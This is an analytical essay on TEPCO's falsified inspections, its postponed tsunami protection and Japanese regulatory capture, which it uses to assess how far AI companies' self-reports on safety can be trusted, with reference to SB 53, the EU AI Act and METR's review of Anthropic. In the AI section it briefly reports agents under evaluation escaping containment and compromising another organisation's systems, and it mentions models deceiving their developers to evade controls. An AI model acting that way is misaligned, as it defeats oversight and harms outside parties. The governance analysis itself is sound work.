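In 2004, TEPCO estimated the first factor at slightly under once in 100,000 years. Its later estimate, which its engineers may have known by the end of 2010, was slightly under once in 10,000 years. Some of the engineers took it for granted that the second factor was close to one, because water above ground level would enter the buildings and knock out both the main and the backup power. On the later estimate, the true risk of containment failure was thousands of times the published risk and exceeded the regulator's rough performance goal of once in 100,000 years.

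TEPCO objects that the method for assessing tsunami risk was still under development in 2011. The estimates did depend heavily on a survey of experts who disagreed, but the second factor did not depend on seismology. Okuyama argues that watertight doors, portable power supplies and drills could have cut that factor to one in ten or one in a hundred at modest cost. Slides for a February 2008 meeting with TEPCO's president had already listed better waterproofing of buildings.

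An important difference from the inspection scandal is that TEPCO falsified nothing in all this, as far as the trials and inquiries show. In the 1990s, maintenance staff hid faults, and TEPCO's lawyers found no sign that head office knew of the rigged leak tests. In 2008, specialists urged senior managers to act, but the managers put it off. The reforms that followed the scandal, such as audits and quality assurance, were meant to catch false records and were poorly suited to challenging an executive's decision to commission more research.

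TEPCO again kept an unwelcome finding from the regulator while it decided what to do about it, much as it had with the cracks, and NISA again depended on the company, this time for the calculation. TEPCO had blamed the earlier concealment partly on a closed division where people did not speak up, and the division had changed little. Sakai, for example, encouraged his subordinates to take up smoking so that they could meet senior staff in the smoking room.

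### What the 2002 clean-up missed

The search for falsified inspections that NISA ordered in August 2002 missed many cases. After the government ordered a new review of records in late 2006, TEPCO reported 199 more falsifications in legally required inspections between 1977 and 2002.

In March 2007, TEPCO disclosed a more serious accident that it had kept from the government for 28 years. On November 2, 1978, during a shutdown of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3, five control rods slipped out of position and started a nuclear chain reaction that lasted about seven and a half hours.

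These events show that TEPCO's account of its own past was still unreliable after five resignations, an internal investigation and a promise of openness. They all date from 2002 or earlier, so they don't show that staff went on falsifying records after the reforms.

On February 28, 2011, TEPCO told NISA that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi on schedule. One was a power distribution board that nobody had properly examined for 11 years. NISA gave the company until June to produce a plan for correcting this, but the tsunami struck before then. No inquiry has traced the meltdowns to these missed inspections, but the lapses suggest that TEPCO was still failing at routine maintenance eight years after the reforms made its own inspections a legal duty.

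### The executives and the courts

Two of the executives later tried over the accident had been involved in the 2002 affair. Tsunehisa Katsumata, then a vice president, led TEPCO's internal investigation. He became president that October and was chairman by 2011. Ichiro Takekuro was among the managers whose pay TEPCO cut, and he later headed the nuclear division. The company made people from its existing leadership responsible for the clean-up and later for nuclear safety. This is only modest evidence that old habits persisted, since a utility has few senior people who know nuclear power.

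Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto for professional negligence. AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* reports that the case concerned the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be obliged to stop the plant. Katsumata died in October 2024. On March 5, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals and closed Katsumata's case because he had died, according to *News Watch* from the anti-nuclear group CNIC.

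In July 2022, TEPCO's shareholders won a ruling from the Tokyo District Court that ordered the three men and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The court called the 2002 earthquake assessment "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). It also found that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", as translated in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025, AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) reported. One plaintiff told Arab News Japan that she was determined to take the case to the Supreme Court.

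In June 2022 the Supreme Court also cleared the state of liability, overruling the Sendai decision on the ground that the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered protection. A seawall built for the predicted earthquake might not have stopped the tsunami from the real one, which was far larger and sent water over a different side of the site. Lower courts still follow that ruling. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) describes a September 2026 judgment that ordered TEPCO, but not the government, to pay evacuees.

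These rulings do not show that the decision of July 2008 was right, because neither court had to decide whether TEPCO behaved well. The criminal court asked whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down, and the Supreme Court asked whether a government order would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court's reasoning also relied on seawalls as the protective measure, whereas the Maebashi District Court had found in 2017 that raising air intakes, or putting backup power on higher ground, would have been enough to avoid the accident.

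### What the inquiries said about capture

The Diet inquiry gave the harshest account of the regulator. Suzuki's *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of the same ten-year review, quotes the inquiry as calling the relationship between utilities and regulators a typical example of "regulatory capture". The inquiry said that neither side wanted shutdowns or lawsuits, so they avoided, weakened or postponed any rule or finding that threatened reactor operation. It cited the revision of the earthquake guidelines and the discussions on severe accidents, where the industry's federation lobbied hard.

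Suzuki attributes regulatory capture partly to knowledge, because the company understands its plant better than the regulator does and can use that advantage to influence the regulator. This explanation fits the inspection scandal and the tsunami evidence equally well, and it doesn't require any official to be corrupt. It also explains how NISA could ask the right question in August 2002 and still not get an answer.

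The government's inquiry, which also reported in 2012, judged TEPCO's motives less harshly. It criticised the company for being divided into separate compartments, where staff lacked an overall view. That matches the failure in 2009, when no department would take up the tsunami problem until another supplied a figure.

In its June 2012 report on the accident, TEPCO maintained that employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Takafumi Anegawa, a TEPCO engineer, thought this inadequate and began writing a supplement on his own initiative, despite opposition from colleagues who saw it as selling out the former management. The supplement became TEPCO's reform plan of March 2013, in which the company conceded that managers had assumed safety was already established and had treated the plants' operating rate as a major concern. TEPCO also acknowledged in the plan that waterproofing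 battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst releases. According to Okuyama, however, neither the plan nor the earlier inquiries detailed how managers had rejected the tsunami group's proposals. The public learned these details only from the trials, between 2017 and 2019. In court, TEPCO has continued to argue that its precautions were appropriate.

### Onagawa, Tokai and the risk of hindsight

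The safe shutdown of the Onagawa plant suggests that a captured regulator was not enough to cause a meltdown. Onagawa, owned by Tohoku Electric, had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the epicentre, and a wave of about 13 metres hit it. Tohoku Electric had insisted on a high site when it planned the plant in the late 1960s, so the ground was 14.8 metres above sea level before the earthquake lowered it by about a metre.

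Onagawa shows that a utility could go well beyond what the government asked, but its owner made the crucial choice decades before NISA existed, so it reveals less about the years after 2002. A better comparison is Tokai Daini, a plant south of Fukushima owned by Japan Atomic Power, in which TEPCO held a stake. Between December 2008 and September 2009, just after Muto's decision, Japan Atomic Power fitted watertight doors and barriers to the plant's buildings. The work cost 33 million yen, according to Okuyama, or less than half a percent of the price of a new core shroud. The 2011 wave was lower at Tokai and never reached the doors, so nobody knows how well they would have worked, but another utility under the same regulator had judged them worth installing.

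In June 2007 an IAEA review team praised Japan's recently amended legal framework for nuclear safety as comprehensive and judged NISA effectively independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It recommended making that independence clearer in law and clarifying the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The team was reviewing institutions and procedures, so it probably could not have discovered that a company had postponed a calculation. Still, if regulatory capture was as obvious then as it may seem now, it is unclear why experienced regulators from other countries missed it.

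The science was also less clear than it looks today. Seismologists interviewed for the government inquiry had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench before 2011, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the inquiry's final report. Some agreed with the 2002 assessment of tsunami earthquakes, while others thought that only certain stretches of the trench could produce them. The government's disaster council left the Fukushima scenario out of its planning in 2006 because no such event was on record there. The 2011 disaster seems to have been two kinds of earthquake at once, a combination that nobody had envisaged. The 15.7-metre estimate was close to the height the water reached, but partly by luck, since it assumed a much smaller earthquake.

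The experts' disagreement about how high a tsunami could be is a good defence against the charge that TEPCO ignored a clear prediction. It does less to justify leaving the plant with no protection against water above 10 metres in the meantime, because uncertainty about the height was itself a reason to waterproof the batteries.

The scandal was a warning in a limited sense. By the end of 2002 the government knew that TEPCO would withhold findings that threatened its operating schedule, and that NISA could not detect this unaided. Both were still true when TEPCO withheld its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. But the cracked shrouds gave no indication of the tsunami risk, and dishonesty at a utility did not always go with unsafe plants. Japan Atomic Power had waterproofed Tokai Daini, yet it later turned out to have altered geological records for another reactor.

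### Whether an independent regulator solves the problem

The NRA, which replaced NISA in 2012, is outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and it reviews every reactor against stricter rules before a restart. If regulatory capture had been the whole problem, these changes should have fixed it. The Hamaoka plant, on the coast where Japan expects a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough, is a test of whether they did.

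Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors, and had to show how violently the ground might shake. It told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and used the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports an outside committee's finding that employees first picked the wave they wanted, then chose the other 19 to make it look like the average. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a contractor selected the waves from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

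With that many to choose from, almost any wave can be made to look typical. A reviewer who sees only the final 20 can confirm that the arithmetic is correct. The inspector at the 1991 leak test was in a similar position.

The NRA did not catch the deception, which the committee dated to 2012 at the latest, and in 2023 it judged the plant's earthquake assumptions "generally appropriate" (Nuclear Engineering International, *Hamaoka safety review suspended*). Senior management at Chubu dismissed concerns that colleagues raised in 2019 and 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). The fraud came out only through the whistleblower's tip of February 2025. The motive was also familiar, as top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application for delays (Associated Press via ABC News, *Japanese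 utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026).

The NRA clearly handled the tip better than the ministry had handled Sugaoka's in 2000. It obtained Chubu's admission within ten months and suspended the review. On January 7, 2026, it announced that it was scrapping the screening, and its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct "a serious challenge to safety regulation", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. A week later, the NRA formally ordered Chubu to report the facts and causes. Reviewers had faulted the ministry for not making this kind of legal demand in Sugaoka's case.

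In September the outside committee confirmed improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Xinhua reported that too few records survived to judge the other 17. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications. In November it asked Satoru Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, to return the equivalent of half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On December 1 Japanese media reported that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case in the most serious of its four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

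The NRA has caught altered data without a whistleblower. In 2020 it halted its review of Japan Atomic Power's Tsuruga Unit 2 after finding 80 alterations and deletions in geological documents, as reported in The Mainichi's *Japanese nuclear power firm inspected following mass data alterations* (2020). The company had rewritten rock sample descriptions it had already submitted, so the reviewers could compare the two versions, whereas at Hamaoka they had never seen the discarded waves. The NRA refused to approve the Tsuruga reactor in November 2024 because it did not meet the safety standards.

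Suzuki, writing before the Hamaoka fraud came to light, worried that the NRA had confused independence with isolation. In Suzuki's account, the regulator sets "homework", a term taken from Tsuyoshi Shiina, a member of the Diet inquiry's secretariat, and the utility tries to get a passing grade instead of making the plant safer. The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had answered such criticism by pointing to its public meetings, where he was confident that companies could not get away with saying anything strange. That system failed for years to catch Chubu's false account of its 20 waves. One large advantage of the new arrangement over the old was that both Hamaoka reactors stayed shut throughout the review, so the company rather than the public bore most of the cost of the delay.

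## What the case implies for AI companies' reports on their own safety

AI companies publish reports on how dangerous their own models are, much as TEPCO reported on the condition of its own reactors. No prominent work on AI governance appears to compare these reports with TEPCO's 2002 falsification case. Published arguments refer instead to the Fukushima accident, nuclear regulation in general, or failures in other industries.

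### Published comparisons

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying the case to AI companies. It cites research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. It argues that AI companies could repeat the pattern with models that they use only internally and that regulators never see. Its main remedy is for companies to document how they traded off risks and why. A federal body would certify this practice, and companies would have their liability capped in return.

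"Strategic overlooking" describes TEPCO's postponed tsunami work better than its falsified inspection records. Maintenance staff knew about the cracks and hid them, and requiring a company to keep records helps little if the records are false.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency cannot be enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential, and that other industries give outsiders good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose outside audits at four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, so an auditor today could not promise to catch a fraud like TEPCO's rigged leak tests. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations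 that assess AI companies, so they have some interest in the demand for audits, although they also want a body to oversee the auditors.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations drifted into disaster in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX cases without anyone intending harm. Staff break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach becomes normal. The paper identifies four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that never reaches the people in charge, and oversight that loses its independence. It finds all four in AI companies. This account fits TEPCO's handling of the cracks, which staff sincerely thought harmless, but not the leak tests, where employees set out to deceive an inspector.

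The TEPCO case itself supports an argument with four premises:

1. The company holds the evidence about its own safety.
2. Reporting bad news costs it time and money.
3. The regulator cannot check the report independently.
4. The penalties for a false report are small.

If these four premises are true, a self-report alone deserves limited trust, even when it is accurate. The argument is about incentives, so it cannot show that any particular report is false. All four largely held for TEPCO before 2002, but they hold to different degrees for AI companies in late 2026.

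### Who holds the evidence

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own safety. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments mostly use public information, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a negative finding. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on how far AI now automates AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Outsiders have one advantage over Japan's inspectors, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. They cannot test models that a company keeps for its own use.

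TEPCO's concealment failed because GE had kept duplicate records. AI companies do much of their safety testing themselves, so there may be no second set of records. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, lets a company redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements make destroying evidence riskier, but the company may still hold the only complete copy.

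Outside auditors could change that. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire them by December 31, under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. How much the auditors help will depend largely on whether they keep their own copies of the records and on who pays them. Payment matters because GE's staff altered reports at the request of TEPCO, their customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

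### What bad news costs, and when a company must report it

Modern Power Systems reported that TEPCO's managers, like their staff, wanted to restart reactors on schedule. AI companies face a similar pressure, because a bad test result can delay a release while competitors carry on. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so people who urge caution must now show that a model is unsafe. But bad results harm AI companies less consistently than they harmed TEPCO, because evidence that a model is dangerously capable may also impress investors.

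TEPCO blamed unclear reporting thresholds for its failure to report cracks, but its staff also cheated on a leak test that had a numerical pass mark. A clear threshold removes an excuse and makes a violation easier to prove, but it doesn't remove the motive to hide problems.

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on AI companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they give the office. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

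The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury after a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are stolen or tampered with, or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody would not clearly qualify. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on a similar break-in in July 2026, in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems.

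The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

For dangers that have not yet caused harm, companies largely write their own thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

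- it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

TEPCO could not change the leak test's pass mark, but an AI company can revise its own thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists an update to the threshold for automated research since the previous report. Such revisions may be improvements. Barkett and colleagues propose treating a change as a sign of learning if it follows new safety information and as a sign of weakening standards if it follows competitors' moves.

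### How a regulator finds out

No US agency licenses advanced AI models the way nuclear regulators license reactors, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. In the EU, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to enforce its power to demand documents from developers and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Japan's ministry also had a legal power to demand reports, but was slow to use it on TEPCO. Outside oversight is also difficult because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate advanced AI by building it, so the knowledge accumulates inside the companies.

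Regulators will therefore still need insiders, and they should protect them better than the ministry did when it gave Kei Sugaoka's name to TEPCO. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not have covered Sugaoka, who worked for a contractor.

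The EU's whistleblower directive, which now applies to breaches of the AI Act, better addresses the failures of 2000. It covers workers at contractors and suppliers. Officials need a whistleblower's explicit consent to reveal their identity to anyone other than the staff authorised to handle the report, apart from narrow legal exceptions. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors and would offer reinstatement and double back pay to people who suffer retaliation.

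### How large the penalties are

According to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N plants*, TEPCO paid no fine in 2002 and was likely to avoid one again for the falsifications it admitted in January 2007, because of the time limit for prosecution.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours, and the largest AI companies do so far faster. Japan's maximum fine after the scandal was also small, roughly the cost of one day's shutdown.

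Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which is the nearest equivalent to the suspension of TEPCO's Unit 1. Penalties are therefore not always small now, but the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

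### METR's review of Anthropic

A recent dispute over self-reporting involves a report that Anthropic published in August 2026 on the risks from its models as of July 15. Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", which is the factor in the company's threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

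The understatement affected the judgment of whether Anthropic had reached its own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

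METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

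Readers cannot fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

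The dispute is about how to summarise an uncertain estimate, and nothing in it suggests falsified data. Anthropic gave the fuller version to an outside evaluator and let it publish the difference, so the case only superficially resembles TEPCO's mismatched English and Japanese inspection reports. This openness counts in favour of self-reporting, at least when a company invites scrutiny. METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text.

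The episode also supports the case against relying on self-reports alone. A reader of the August report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two. The correction came nearly four months after the date the report covered. At twice the earlier pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. The correction also depended on Anthropic's consent. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, and the company could decline individual requests for data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report's section on misaligned models, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions.

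In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a necessary tradeoff, but endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would give the government the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has few agreed measurements. The 1991 leak at Fukushima Daiichi was several times the allowed limit, so the containment had clearly failed. METR's benchmark estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. An estimate that uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company can honestly prefer one reading, and an auditor may have no basis for calling it wrong. This makes false reports harder to prove and gives companies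 more room to choose a favourable analysis. Chubu Electric seriously misled its regulator by making such a choice at Hamaoka.

Some AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). TEPCO volunteered nothing comparable before GE's records came out. Still, a company that reports one fault may be hiding others, as TEPCO did with the Unit 2 shroud in 1994.

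One case also cannot show how often self-reports are false. TEPCO's falsification is known because insiders exposed it. Utilities that reported honestly left no scandal to study, and neither did any that falsified records and were never caught. Barkett and colleagues concede a similar limit in their study of three disasters, which can show how organisations drift but not how often that drift ends in failure.

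The US nuclear industry is the best-known example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO a considerable success. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling.

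Rees argued that peer pressure from INPO was effective partly because utilities knew the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could step in. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

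INPO's detailed reports are confidential, which encourages plants to be candid, but the regulator can see them. An AI equivalent could copy that arrangement, but review by peers would be harder to copy. Most US utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes, and they all stood to suffer from another accident. AI companies may also all stand to suffer from an accident at one of them, but they compete directly, and Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence because competitors could use it.
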